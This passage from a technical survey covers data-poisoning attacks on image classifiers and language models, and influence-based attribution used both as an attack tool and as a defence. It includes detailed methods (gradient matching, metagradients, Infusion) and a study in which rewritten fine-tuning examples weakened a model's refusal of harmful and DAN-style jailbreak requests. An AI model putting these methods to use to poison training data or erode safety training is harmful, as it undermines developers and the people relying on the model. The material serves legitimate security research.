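The attack therefore searches for the altered images with the highest combined TracIn score, normalized for the gradients' lengths. With only one altered image, C is the cosine similarity between two examples' gradients. Bae and colleagues list this measure, which they call Grad-Cos, among methods for explaining predictions by training examples.

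Apart from normalisation, gradient matching alters an image's pixels in the direction vB, where B is the mixed derivative from the influence formula. The influence attack uses vH⁻¹B, with a factor for the size of the dataset and a sign that depends on whether the attacker wants to raise or lower the loss. Gradient matching leaves out the inverse Hessian, which takes the most computation and causes much of the trouble with influence estimates in deep networks.

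### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Geiping and colleagues altered 1 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training images, changing each pixel value by up to 16 levels. They trained eight new ResNet-18 networks on the poisoned data for each of ten random combinations of target and category.

| Attack | Success rate, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 90% |
| MetaPoison | 42.5% |
| Bullseye, a newer feature-matching method | 3.75% |
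| The feature-matching method of Shafahi and colleagues | 1.25% |

An attempt counted as a success only if the network assigned the target image to the attacker's category. Accuracy on other images fell by about 0.1 percentage points.

Halving the bound to 8 levels made the attack much weaker. On a benchmark of 100 fixed scenarios, images crafted on ResNet-18 succeeded 45 per cent of the time against ResNet-18, 36 per cent against MobileNet-V2 and 8 per cent against VGG11. Crafting them on six surrogates, two of each design, raised the success rate against VGG11 to 35 per cent. No earlier attack on the benchmark averaged more than 3 per cent.

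Random shifts and flips during the victim's training also weakened the attack. In one test with the 16-level bound, they reduced its success rate from 100 per cent to 32.5 per cent. The rate rose to 91 per cent when the attacker applied similar changes while crafting the images.

The main ImageNet experiments altered 0.1 per cent of the training images, with bounds that included 8 levels. In one example, altered pictures of Labradors made a network classify a chosen picture of an otter as a Labrador. With half as many altered images and a bound of 8 levels, the attack still succeeded 80 per cent of the time against a newly trained ResNet-18.

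ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories, so a tenth of one per cent is about 1,280 images, or roughly one whole category. Because the attack alters only images from the category it wants the network to choose, an attacker with that budget would have to control nearly every Labrador picture in the dataset to make the network label one otter as a Labrador. *MetaPoison* had noted this limit and showed that an attacker can spread the altered images over many categories. That approach succeeded 40 to 50 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10 when 10 per cent of the data was altered.

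Two further tests were closer to real conditions. When the victim used a random half of the poisoned ImageNet data, the attack succeeded in all five runs, and with 30 per cent of the data it succeeded in three of five. Against Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service with an undisclosed network and training method, the attack needed a bound of 32 levels. The attacker's category appeared among the service's top five answers in all five runs, but came first in only one.

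Disguising several unrelated images at once was harder. With 1 per cent of CIFAR-10 altered, the success rate was 90 per cent for one target, 65 per cent per target for two, and 36 per cent per target for four, because the changes had to be divided among the targets' gradients.

### Cost

*MetaPoison* reports that crafting 500 images for CIFAR-10 takes about 6 GPU-hours, which many attackers could manage. The computation grows quickly with the dataset, however, because every simulated step includes clean images as well as altered ones and the method maintains 24 networks. Geiping and colleagues calculated that the full procedure takes as much computation as 8,893 passes of ordinary training, and estimated that poisoning ImageNet for a ResNet-18 would take more than 500 GPU-days. Gradient matching took less than four GPU-hours. That is a reduction of more than 3,000 times, though it compares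 an estimated time with a measured one.

The attack needs less computation because it uses a single trained network, which an attacker can download, and calculates gradients only for the altered images. The attacker therefore does not need the rest of the victim's training data.

### Defences tested against gradient matching

Koh and Liang had hoped that a defender might detect altered images from their features inside the network. Geiping and colleagues found that images altered by gradient matching lay about as far from the centre of their category as clean ones. They also tried a filter that removes outliers. When it discarded 500 images from the attacked category, 248 of them were poisoned, compared with the 200 expected if the images had been chosen at random.

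The test was unusually hard for the filter because the attacker had altered 4 per cent of CIFAR-10, all in one category. That is 2,000 of the category's 5,000 images, and a method that looks for rare examples is unlikely to work when 40 per cent of a category is poisoned. The filter might do better against the 1 per cent attack, which alters one in ten of the category's images.

The other defence came from differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much any one example can affect the model. At each step, the developer caps the size of the gradient and adds random noise. Adding enough noise to push the attack's success rate below 15 per cent also lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 20 percentage points. An attacker who knew the noise level could recover some of the lost success by adding similar noise while crafting the images. The defence tested was a simplified version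 that capped the gradient of each batch instead of each example, so the figures may not apply to the stricter version.

### A useful direction and an accurate score

Even if estimates of training influence are unreliable in deep networks, a cruder estimate can guide an attack on one, because the attacker needs only a direction that lowers the adversarial loss on the whole and can correct it along the way. A developer explaining a prediction needs accurate scores for individual images, often to decide which of two images mattered more.

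Repeating the calculation corrects much of the error in these attacks. In gradient matching, the attacker recalculates the direction after every small change to the pixels. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 40 per cent of the time with 50 rounds and 91 per cent with 250. Koh and Liang went further and retrained the last layer after every round. A ranking of training images involves no such feedback, because checking it would require the retraining that the estimate is meant to avoid.

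Combining many images also helps the attacker. Suppose each of 500 altered images actually lowers the adversarial loss by 1 unit, but the estimate for each has a random error of about 5 units. A ranking of these images would be almost pure noise. But their total effect is 500 units, and if the errors are independent, the typical error in the estimated total is only about 112 units (5 × √500). Errors shared by all the images would not cancel.

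Leaving out the inverse Hessian illustrates the difference further. Take two parameters with curvatures of 4 and 0.01, so that the inverse Hessian multiplies the first by 0.25 and the second by 100. Let the target's gradient be v = (1, 1) and a training image's gradient be g = (1, −0.5). Their plain dot product is

1 − 0.5 = 0.5

which suggests that training on the image lowers the target's loss. With the inverse Hessian, the result is

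0.25 × 1 − 100 × 0.5 = −49.75

which suggests the opposite. A developer who ranked images by dot products would put this one on the wrong side of zero, as happened with the handwritten 7s that Koh and Liang examined.

An attacker can reduce the risk of such reversals by changing the image until its gradient matches v. With g = (1, 1), the two results are 2 and 100.25, both positive. The same is true for any Hessian whose curvatures are all positive, because v · H⁻¹v is then greater than zero. The perturbation bound usually prevents a perfect match, so some risk remains, but the attacker can choose images for which the crude estimate is likely to be right. Someone explaining a prediction can't do this, because they have to score the training images as they are.

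Repetition cannot correct every error, because gradient matching keeps the surrogate's parameters fixed. After 250 rounds, the images may work very well on that surrogate but badly on the victim's network, as happened when images crafted on ResNet-18 were used against VGG11. Basu et al. and Bae et al. compared scores for removing whole images and did not test directions for changing pixels. Their low correlations are a good reason to distrust a ranking of training images in a deep network, but they are little evidence that the network is safe from an attack based on the same gradients.

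## 2025 and 2026: Newer estimators applied to training images

Gradient matching became practical by avoiding both differentiation through the victim model's whole training run and inversion of the Hessian, which are difficult to compute. By 2025, researchers could differentiate exactly through the training of large networks and approximate the inverse Hessian with a manageable amount of computation. They have since used both methods to poison image classifiers.

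### Differentiating through a whole training run

A metagradient is the gradient of a trained model's output with respect to something chosen before training, such as the learning rate or the pixels of a training image. It is calculated from the steps that training actually took, whereas the influence formula uses the finished parameters and assumes that training has reached a minimum.

Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, which starts at 0, and one training example, x, with the loss ½(θ − x)². With a step size of 0.5, each step moves θ halfway to x. After two steps θ is 0.75x, so raising x by 1 raises the final θ by 0.75. A program can find this number by working backwards:

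1. The last step contributed 0.5 for each unit of x.
2. The step before it also contributed 0.5, but the last step halved the value it started from, so only 0.25 of this remains.
3. The total is 0.75.

The influence formula gives 1, which would be correct if training had continued until θ reached x.

In a real network, the program has to revisit the parameters from every training step, in reverse order. Storing everything needed for this would take terabytes even for MNIST. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) solved this problem in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* with an algorithm called REPLAY, which saves the parameters at a few points and recreates the rest by repeating parts of the training run. For T steps and a chosen number k, REPLAY stores about k × log_k(T) sets of parameters and does the work of 1 + log_k(T) training runs. With 1,024 steps and k = 32, it stores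 64 sets and does the work of three runs. Repeating part of the training must give identical results, so the program fixes the order of the data and every other random choice.

### Why training must first be made smooth

An exact metagradient can still be useless. When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to standard training procedures, the metagradients were often infinite and generally didn't help improve anything. If a slight change to a training image changes the course of later training steps, the metagradient at the starting point predicts very little.

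They therefore devised a smoothness test that needs no metagradient. They pick a random direction for changing the training images and train the network three times: on the original images, on images moved a small distance in that direction, and on images moved twice as far. If the parameters shift the same way in both halves of the move, training is smooth. The score runs from −1 to 1 and gives more weight to parameters that moved a lot.

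Standard ways of training a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 scored poorly. Widening the network, scaling down its final output and moving the normalisation layers before the activation functions all raised the score, with a small loss of accuracy. Metagradients were much more effective on the smoother versions.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) used the same calculation for training-data attribution in *MAGIC*. The metagradient with respect to each training example's weight is the exact influence function, and computing it doesn't require inverting a Hessian. They removed a random 1 per cent of CIFAR-10's training images, retrained a ResNet-9 and compared the predicted losses with the actual ones. The rank correlation was 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. The predictions became less accurate as they removed more of the data.

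This suggests that much of the error in earlier influence estimates came from the approximations and random variation between training runs. But MAGIC predicts how one particular run would have turned out, with the same starting parameters and order of images. A poisoner seldom knows either, and would have to average over many simulated runs. The result also depends on smooth training. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) reports that the validity of these scores varies with the training recipe.

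Computation also limits the method. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) points out that a single metagradient can predict the effect of removing any subset of the training data, but only for one test image. Each further test image needs its own metagradient, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model.

### Poisoning with metagradients

Engstrom and colleagues also used metagradients to alter training data. Their aim was to damage a CIFAR-10 classifier's overall accuracy. They gave the attacker 1,000 of the 40,000 training examples, and the attack repeats four steps:

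1. Train a new network on the 39,000 clean examples and the current versions of the other 1,000.
2. Measure its loss on a batch of validation images, which are separate from both the training and the test images.
3. Use REPLAY to find how that loss changes with each pixel and label of the 1,000 examples.
4. Move every one of these values a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss, then pull back any that have become invalid.

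Accuracy on the test images fell from 92.4 to 78 per cent. For comparison, a single-layer network trained on clean data reaches 83 per cent. The strongest earlier attack, Gradient Cancelling, lowered accuracy by less than one point. It first finds inaccurate parameters close to the original ones, then creates data whose total gradient there is almost zero, so that the parameters would barely change if training reached that point. Its inventors had reported a larger effect. Engstrom and colleagues attribute the difference to their own requirement that every pixel value be one an image can contain.

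This attack was easier than a clean-label one in two respects. The pixels could take any valid value, however far from the original. The attack also optimised the labels, treating each as a set of probabilities, so an example could be partly "cat" and partly "truck". The 14-point fall therefore doesn't separate the effect of the labels from that of the pixels. The attack was harder in another respect, because lowering accuracy on thousands of unseen images takes a much broader change to the model than getting one target image misclassified.

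An attacker can't make the victim train smoothly, so Engstrom and colleagues also trained a network in the standard way on the poisoned examples. Its accuracy fell from 92.8 to 82.6 per cent. Most of the damage carried over, so an attacker could calculate the changes on a smoothly trained surrogate and use them against an ordinary victim.

The same method could target a single image if the attacker replaced the average validation loss with the loss on that image. Engstrom and colleagues did not test this.

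### EK-FAC

Metagradients avoid the Hessian, whereas EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) makes its inverse affordable through a series of simplifications:

1. Treat the network's outputs as if they changed linearly with its parameters. The resulting matrix, called the Gauss–Newton Hessian, has no negative curvature for the usual losses.
2. Ignore interactions between layers, so that each layer has its own, smaller matrix.
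3. Approximate each layer's matrix by combining two much smaller ones, one that describes the layer's inputs and one that describes the gradients at its outputs.
4. Use the small matrices to find a set of directions in parameter space, and measure the curvature along each direction from the data.

Inverting the result only requires adding a small damping constant to the curvature along each direction and dividing by the sum. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 weights, so its full matrix would have about 69 billion entries, while the two small matrices together have about 524,000.

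Once a program has fitted EK-FAC to a model, it can reuse the result for any number of test images, so EK-FAC needs less computation than MAGIC to explain many predictions, although MAGIC is faster for a single one. But EK-FAC is much less accurate. In Ilyas and Engstrom's test, its predictions correlated only weakly with the results of retraining.

### Infusion

Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *Infusion*, brought Koh and Liang's attack to a network in which every layer trains, using EK-FAC in place of the more exact calculation. They trained a small ResNet on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images for ten epochs, meaning ten passes through the data. For each target image and each category they wanted the network to choose, the attack then runs as follows:

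1. Compute the gradient of the chosen category's log-probability on the target image, with respect to the parameters, and multiply it by EK-FAC's inverse Hessian. Call the result s.
2. Use s to score all 45,000 training images, and pick the 100 that most reduce the chosen category's probability.
3. Put s into Koh and Liang's formula to find the direction for changing the pixels of each selected image.
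4. Take 50 small steps in the direction that should raise the probability, and keep the image's label.
5. Return to the network as it was after nine epochs, swap in the altered images, and train for the tenth epoch.

If the target is a car and the attacker wants the network to classify it as a ship, the network probably learns to recognise similar cars from the selected images. The attack changes what the network learns from those images.

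Rosser and colleagues tried four other sets of images: random images, those that most raised the probability, those with the largest effect in either direction, and the last 100 in the training order. All four worked markedly less well, so an ordinary influence ranking did help the attacker choose which images to change. They didn't try ranking images by how much changing their pixels could achieve, which might have worked even better.

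### What the 2,000 trials show

Rosser and colleagues attacked 200 test images, targeting each of the ten categories in turn. The target category's probability rose in all 2,000 trials. It was the network's top prediction in 10 per cent of trials before the attack and 37.35 per cent afterwards.

The 10 per cent follows from the design, because the ten goals for each image include the category the network already predicts, so exactly one trial in ten starts with the desired answer. In the other 1,800 trials, the attack had to change the prediction, and it did so in 547, or 30 per cent. A few of these changes may be corrections, because one of the ten goals is the image's true category and the network will have misclassified some images initially.

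The perfect record is also less impressive than it sounds, because any rise in probability counts as a success, however small. The attack raised the probability by 23.2 percentage points on average, but results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 27.6 points. The log-odds rose by 5.14 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 170. An increase of that size would take a category from 0.1 per cent to about 15 per cent, which is usually not enough to change the prediction.

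Rosser and colleagues describe the changes as imperceptible and give a perturbation bound of 1.0, but they don't state the scale of the pixel values, so it is hard to tell how visible the changes were. If pixels run from 0 to 1, a bound of 1.0 allows any change. The step size may have been what limited the changes. Fifty steps of 0.001 add up to at most 0.05 if each step moves every pixel value by the same fixed amount, as in the fast gradient sign method. On a scale from 0 to 1, that is about 13 levels out of 255. If the program first divided the pixel values by their standard deviation, as is common for CIFAR-10, it is only about 3 levels. The limit may therefore have been stricter or looser than the 8-level bound common in other work.

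Retraining for one epoch helped the attacker considerably. The retrained network shared its first nine epochs with the one used to calculate the changes, and it trained on each altered image once, just before training ended. If an attacker alters a dataset before anyone trains on it, the network starts from random parameters instead. When Rosser and colleagues retrained for longer, up to all ten epochs, the effect generally shrank, even though the network trained on the altered images more often. This fits Bae and colleagues' argument that influence estimates describe small movements away from the finished parameters. The one-epoch result is most relevant to a victim who briefly continues training a model that the attacker already has.

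### Baselines and transfer

Rosser and colleagues compared Infusion with three simpler attacks, running each 50 times:

- Random noise with the same maximum change per pixel had almost no effect, so the calculated direction was essential.
- Replacing the single most influential training image with a copy of the target, labelled as the attacker's category, did much less than Infusion.
- Replacing all 100 selected images with such copies generally did more than Infusion, though Infusion came close in some trials.

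Both kinds of copying break the clean-label condition, and anyone who looked through the dataset could spot 100 pictures of the same car labelled "ship". Infusion has the advantage of avoiding this, but gradient matching avoids it too, and Rosser and colleagues did not include that method in the comparison.

They also tested whether images altered with one network would affect another, using the ResNet and a simple convolutional network with a different optimiser. They tried every pair of true and chosen categories, with three test images for each pair. Changes calculated on the simple network generally worked better against the ResNet than the reverse, and some pairs of categories transferred far better than others. In many pairs, the probability rose by 20 to 50 percentage points, but those figures are the best result for each pair. A typical attempt did worse, and Rosser and colleagues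 call the transfer weak.

### Four poisoning methods compared

The table compares the two newer attacks with Koh and Liang's attack and the gradient-matching attack of Geiping and colleagues. Each result is from the main test on a network with the same architecture as the one the attacker used.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Training data altered | Victim's training | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
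| Influence functions, 2017 | The network, all the training data and the ability to repeat training | 1 of 1,800 images (0.06%), invisibly | Last layer only | Misclassify one chosen image | 57% of targets |
| Gradient matching, 2020 | A trained surrogate and the images to alter | 1%, by up to 16 levels per pixel value | All layers, from scratch | Move one chosen image to a chosen category | 90% of attempts |
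| Metagradients, 2025 | The training procedure, the training data and separate validation images | 2.5%, pixels and labels, with no limit on the change | All layers, from scratch, with smooth settings | Lower overall accuracy | From 92.4% to 78% |
| Infusion, 2026 | A trained model and its training data, or close substitutes | 0.2%, size of change unclear | All layers, final epoch only | Move one chosen image to a chosen category | 30% of trials in which the answer could change |

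Gradient matching provides the strongest evidence that a targeted attack can work under realistic training, because its victim models were trained from new random parameters. It also altered about five times as much of the data as Infusion, so the gap between 90 and 30 per cent doesn't show which method finds the better direction. Comparing the directions would require using the same target images, perturbation bound, number of altered images and training procedure for both methods.

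Infusion adds evidence that an attack can work with rough estimates. EK-FAC predicted the effects of removing training images poorly in Ilyas and Engstrom's test, yet Infusion's pixel changes, calculated with EK-FAC, raised the probability of the desired category every time. A more accurate estimator might do better, and metagradients are the obvious candidate. But they would take far more computation, because 2,000 combinations of image and category would need 2,000 separate metagradients, each equivalent to several training runs. Recalculating any of them to correct the direction would add to that.

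### Smaller effects on language models

Rosser and colleagues also applied Infusion to text, with much weaker results. They trained a language model with 8 million parameters on short children's stories, then edited 100 stories to make the model favour one animal's name over another, such as "cat" over "bee". The edits usually shifted the probabilities in the intended direction, but the new name became more probable than the correct one in only about 0.1 per cent of places.

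One possible reason comes from experiments with simple letter-substitution ciphers, where the attack barely changed the prediction of a model that was confident of the right answer and mainly strengthened tendencies the model already had. The model, the dataset and the kind of edit all differed from the image experiments, so several causes probably contributed. Text is also harder to alter gradually, because a word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel can be shifted by one level out of 255.

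Other researchers have had more success by generating new text. In *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (2026), Thrush, Park and colleagues trained a text generator to paraphrase Wikipedia articles, rewarding each paraphrase according to its metagradient. When they trained the language model GPT-2 on these paraphrases, the changes in a 21 × 21 block of its weights formed a QR code.

In these experiments, the generator failed when Thrush and colleagues calculated the metagradient as if GPT-2 were trained by plain gradient descent, even with many learning rates to choose from. It succeeded when the calculation included Adam, a more elaborate optimiser. For a single step of plain gradient descent, the metagradient reduces to a dot product between two gradients, similar to the quantity used in gradient matching. A dot product can be accurate enough to change one prediction but too crude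 to set the signs of 441 separate weights.

### Rewriting influential examples

In September 2026, Luo, Wang and colleagues asked in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* whether influence scores identify useful training examples to change, even when the scores poorly predict the effect of removing those examples. They studied four language models fine-tuned on pairs of instructions and responses. They focused on abstention, where a model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer.

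The researchers used EK-FAC to select the 2.5 per cent of examples that should most encourage abstention and the 2.5 per cent that should most discourage it. They then deleted the selected examples, doubled their weight, or kept the instructions and rewrote the responses. Influence scores are supposed to predict the effects of deletion and doubling, but these effects were weak and sometimes the opposite of what was predicted. Rewriting the responses strongly increased or decreased abstention, as the researchers intended, and had a larger effect than rewriting randomly selected examples.

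A second experiment tested how well a model with 7 billion parameters refuses harmful requests. The table shows its scores on three safety tests, where higher is better. "Influential" means the examples that should most encourage refusal.

| Change to the training examples | HarmBench | WildJailbreak, harmful requests | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Delete influential examples | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
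| Rewrite influential examples to discourage refusal | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Rewrite random examples to discourage refusal | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.52 |

Rewriting examples did far more damage than deleting them on all three tests. Choosing the examples by influence increased the damage a lot on HarmBench and hardly at all on WildJailbreak, while on DAN, randomly chosen examples did more harm. Much of the effect therefore came from the new responses, regardless of which examples were rewritten.

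For image classifiers, the closest equivalent to a new response is a new label, which a clean-label attacker can't supply. Luo and colleagues' results are still consistent with Infusion's test of different ways to select images. In both studies, influence scores helped to find examples worth altering, and the effect came from changing what the model learned from those examples.

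## 2017 to 2026: Explanations tested as safeguards

The calculations that help an attacker alter a training image can also help a defender find it. In gradient matching, the attacker reduces the angle between the poisoned images' combined gradient and the target's. A defender who has the training data and the misclassified target can measure the angle between each training image's gradient and the target's, then inspect the closest matches. The attacker can't easily avoid leaving this evidence, because training images that have no effect on the target can't cause the error.

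How well explanations work as safeguards depends on what they are used for. A developer debugging a model looks for mistakes that nobody has tried to hide. An investigator starts from a known wrong prediction and looks for its cause. Assurance is much harder because the developer has to show that the model will withstand an attacker who knows which checks to expect, and has to do so before anything has gone wrong.

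### Debugging: wrong labels in spam data

Koh and Liang tested influence functions as a debugging tool on Enron1, a public collection of spam and ordinary email. They switched the labels on a random 10 per cent of the 4,147 training emails and trained a logistic regression model on the emails' words. They then simulated a person checking the emails one at a time and correcting any wrong labels, and compared different orders for checking them.

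Without access to test data, they measured each email's influence on itself. If g is the gradient of the email's loss, the score is

g · H⁻¹ g

Each email's score, divided by the number of emails, estimates how much the loss on that email would rise if the developer removed it from the training set. A mislabelled email tends to score highly because its label conflicts with the rest of the data. Across 40 repetitions with different labels switched, checking the highest-scoring emails first repaired the dataset with fewer checks than going in random order or starting with the highest training loss.

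TracIn's ranking of mislabelled CIFAR-10 pictures was similarly useful. These experiments are good evidence that influence scores help people find labelling mistakes faster. But the mistakes were random, whereas an attacker would choose which labels to switch or, in a clean-label attack, leave them all unchanged.

### Why poisoned images can get low scores

In *Identifying a Training-Set Attack’s Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) tested influence rankings on a case that should have been very easy. They trained networks to tell frogs from aeroplanes on 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, plus 150 MNIST images of a handwritten 0 labelled "aeroplane". Networks trained without the 150 images classified a 0 almost at random, while networks trained with them always labelled it "aeroplane", so those images were clearly responsible. A ranking of training images by their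 influence on a new 0 should put them at the top.

The table shows each method's score. A score of 1 means every added image ranked above every CIFAR-10 image, and a random order would score about 0.015.

| Method | Original score | After renormalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| TracIn, counting an image only when a training step used it | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| TracIn, counting every image at every checkpoint | 0.31 | 0.98 |

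The original methods failed because they give low scores to images that the network has learned well. An image's gradient shrinks as the network becomes more confident of its label. The network quickly learns 150 similar, simple images, after which each has a tiny gradient. In a sense the low scores are correct, because removing one image would change little while the other 149 remained. But they are misleading about the combined effect of all 150, and poisoning attacks usually rely on the combined effect of many images.

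Hammoudeh and Lowd corrected this by dividing every gradient by its length, which they call renormalised influence. Applied to the checkpoint version of TracIn, it gives a score they call GAS, for gradient aggregated similarity:

GAS = Σ αₖ (vₖ · gₖ) / (‖vₖ‖ ‖gₖ‖), summed over the checkpoints k

Here αₖ is the step size, vₖ is the gradient for the test image with the finished model's predicted label, and gₖ is the gradient for the training image. After a successful attack, the predicted label is the attacker's, so each term is the cosine that gradient matching tries to increase. The attacker computes this cosine for all the altered images together at one set of parameters, while the defender computes it for each image at several stages of training.

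### Finding the target as well as the poison

GAS can also help find the target when nobody has reported an error. Most predictions depend weakly on many training images, whereas the target of a poisoning attack has an unusual number of very influential ones. Hammoudeh and Lowd turned this into a procedure:

1. Compute the GAS scores of all training images for each test image that the defender is worried about.
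2. For each test image, measure how far the highest scores lie above the median, relative to the normal spread. The test images with the most extreme scores are the likely targets.
3. For a likely target, remove the training images with extreme scores and retrain. Repeat until the prediction changes.

They tested two attacks on image classifiers. The first was a clean-label attack with 50 poisoned images among 25,000. The true target ranked first about three times in four, and the procedure removed 65 per cent of the poisoned images and 0.02 per cent of the clean ones (about five images). An earlier defence designed for this attack had removed 4.3 per cent of the clean data. The second was a backdoor attack with 150 poisoned images among 10,000. The procedure removed 88 per cent of the poisoned images and 0.5 per cent of the clean ones. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most 0.1 percentage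 points.

The attack's success rate on each target examined was zero after the clean-up, but the procedure guarantees this by removing images until the prediction changes. The more informative result is that the attack's success rate on the backdoor's other targets fell from 90.5 to 11.9 per cent, even though the procedure had examined only one target.

### Investigation: starting from one known error

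Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Influence*, assume that the investigator has one misclassified test image and knows nothing about the attack. Their method looks for training images that support this particular wrong answer:

1. Use EK-FAC, the approximation behind Infusion, to score every training image's influence on the wrong prediction.
2. Give the test image a random label, alter it by blurring, rotating or recolouring it, and compute the scores again.
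3. Repeat with several different alterations, and flag each training image whose score falls sharply in nearly all of them.
4. Remove the flagged images and retrain.

The researchers compared this with two simpler methods that flag any training image with a high enough score. One used EK-FAC, and the other used TRAK, which compresses each example's gradient by random projection to keep the calculation manageable. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 with 500 of the 50,000 training images poisoned. The first figure in each cell is the share of poisoned images found, and the second is the share of flagged images that were poisoned. Flagging images at random would make the second figure about 1 per cent.

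| Attack | TRAK | EK-FAC | Delta-Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet, a backdoor with a small patch | 93.6% / 1.9% | 67.1% / 2.8% | 99.1% / 17.6% |
| Backdoor with a faint pattern over the whole image | 70.6% / 1.4% | 100% / 2.9% | 100% / 13.3% |
| Gradient matching | 49.8% / 1.0% | 17.4% / 0.8% | 19.4% / 3.3% |

Li and colleagues write that EK-FAC and TRAK often fail to trace errors to the poisoned images, but in their results false alarms are at least as serious a problem as missed images. EK-FAC found every image with the faint pattern, but only by flagging roughly 17,000 images, a third of the dataset. TRAK found half of the gradient-matching images by flagging about half of the dataset, which is no better than chance. Even Delta-Influence flagged about five clean images for every poisoned one in its best CIFAR-10 result.

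They say little about why the simpler methods do badly. Part of the reason may be that well-learned images get low scores, although Hammoudeh and Lowd demonstrated that problem on older estimators. Another likely reason is that an influence score mixes an image's general importance with its connection to one wrong answer. An unusual but clean picture of a truck may affect many predictions, including the one under investigation. Comparing the scores before and after relabelling the test image should cancel much of this general effect.

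A further experiment fits that account. Against the BadNet backdoor, the method detected 97.5 per cent of the poisoned images when only the label was changed, but only 4.0 per cent of the images it flagged were poisoned. When only the picture was changed, it detected 68.9 per cent, and 14.4 per cent of the flagged images were poisoned. Changing both gave better results on both measures than either change alone.

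Retraining without the images that Delta-Influence flagged brought the attack's success rate below 5 per cent in all six combinations of three attacks and two datasets, while EK-FAC did so in three. Delta-Influence stopped the gradient matching attack on CIFAR-10 despite finding only about 97 of the 500 poisoned images. When the researchers instead removed the other 403, the attack still succeeded every time. They conclude that only a few of the poisoned images make the attack succeed. The comparison is uneven because the flagged set also contained nearly 3,000 clean images, and removing them may have helped to stop the attack.

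The starting point also matters. When Li and colleagues started from a known poisoned training image instead of the misclassified test image, they found only 8.4 per cent of the poisoned images from the gradient-matching attack on CIFAR-10, and the attack still worked. Starting from more misclassified images improved the results. Against BadNet on ImageNette, the share of flagged images that were poisoned rose from 49 per cent with one misclassified image to 67 per cent with five.

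An influence method can therefore make it worthwhile for an investigator to retrain without the flagged images, if losing some clean data is acceptable. It provides much weaker evidence for accusing whoever supplied a flagged image, since most flagged images on CIFAR-10 were clean.

### Adding noise that counteracts poison

A defender can also run the influence attack in reverse. Van, Carey and Wu (2023), in *HINT* (Healthy Influential-Noise based Training), alter training images to reduce the model's errors. They replace the attacker's target with 1,000 clean validation images. If a is the influence of each pixel on the average loss for those images, the method repeats

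δ ← δ − γa

where δ is the change to a training image and γ is a scaling factor. It then pulls δ back within a bound of 16 levels per pixel value. An attacker moves along *a* to raise a loss, and HINT moves against it to lower one. In the main tests, HINT altered the half of the training images with the most influence and updated the noise three times during training on CIFAR-10.

The first test used a mixture of four attacks that lower overall accuracy. The table gives accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images. The comparison defence, ATDA, is a form of adversarial training adapted to poisoned data.

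| Training images poisoned | No defence | HINT | ATDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9% | 93.6% | 91.8% |
| 40% | 91.7% | 92.1% | 89.9% |
| 60% | 83.5% | 91.9% | 90.0% |
| All | 48.6% | 90.8% | 89.4% |

HINT made little difference until more than 40 per cent of the images were poisoned, and then it prevented most of the damage. ATDA, which uses no influence functions, did the same. HINT outperformed ATDA by 1 to 3 percentage points at every level of poisoning.

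Van and colleagues also tested targeted attacks that altered 1 per cent of CIFAR-10. Gradient matching succeeded in all five trials without a defence and in none with HINT. Two other defences also stopped it every time. HINT reduced the successes from four to one against MetaPoison and from five to one against two feature-matching attacks. With only five trials, though, an attack with a true success rate of 30 per cent would fail in all five about one time in six.

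With 60 per cent of the data poisoned, accuracy was 92.1 per cent when HINT altered only the most influential quarter of the images, slightly higher than the 91.7 per cent when it altered all of them. The experiment did not test altering a randomly chosen quarter, so the small gain may come from altering fewer images rather than from choosing the most influential ones.

### Training a model to look in the right place

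*Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* describes a way to defend against adversarial test images by training the model with several penalties. One discourages changes in the prediction and the Grad-CAM map when an adversarial perturbation is added to the image. Another, the guidance term, penalises differences between the map and a picture of the regions the model should use. People would normally have to mark these regions by hand. To save this labour, the method uses a greyscale copy of the image instead. This is a crude substitute, because a bright wall behind a black dog would count as more important than the dog.

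The next table shows accuracy under a ten-step gradient attack that changed each pixel value by at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 5 on the usual 0 to 255 scale. All four datasets contain the same five kinds of object.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Full method | Full method without the guidance term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 38.5% | 98.2% | 97.3% |
| LabelMe | 4.2% | 55.7% | 55.7% |
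| SUN09 | 7.0% | 52.2% | 55.2% |
| VOC2007 | 13.0% | 45.2% | 47.6% |

Accuracy on unaltered images rose by 1 to 3 points on all four datasets. Accuracy under attack improved by a large amount, but almost none of that gain came from the guidance term, which directs the model to particular parts of the image. Across these four datasets and four more of wildlife photographs, adding the term raised accuracy under attack on two, left it unchanged on one and lowered it on five.

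The paper credits the guidance term with improving the explanations, but the benefit was inconsistent on one of the paper's measures, which is how far the model's confidence falls when the highlighted region is removed. A larger fall suggests that the map found something the model uses. With the guidance term, the fall was larger on four datasets and smaller on the other four.

The robustness itself looks more credible, because the results show no obvious sign of masked gradients. Iterative attacks did more damage than the fast gradient sign method, and accuracy fell as the perturbation bound grew. The results support adversarial training as a defence much more than they support explanations.

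### AmI and the attacker who kept trying

Some defenders use feature attribution to detect adversarial examples. The best-known case is AmI ("Attacks meet Interpretability"), which Tao and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2018. AmI protects a face-recognition network. According to *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (2025), it is based on the premise that an accurate prediction should rely on features that people understand, such as the eyes, nose and mouth.

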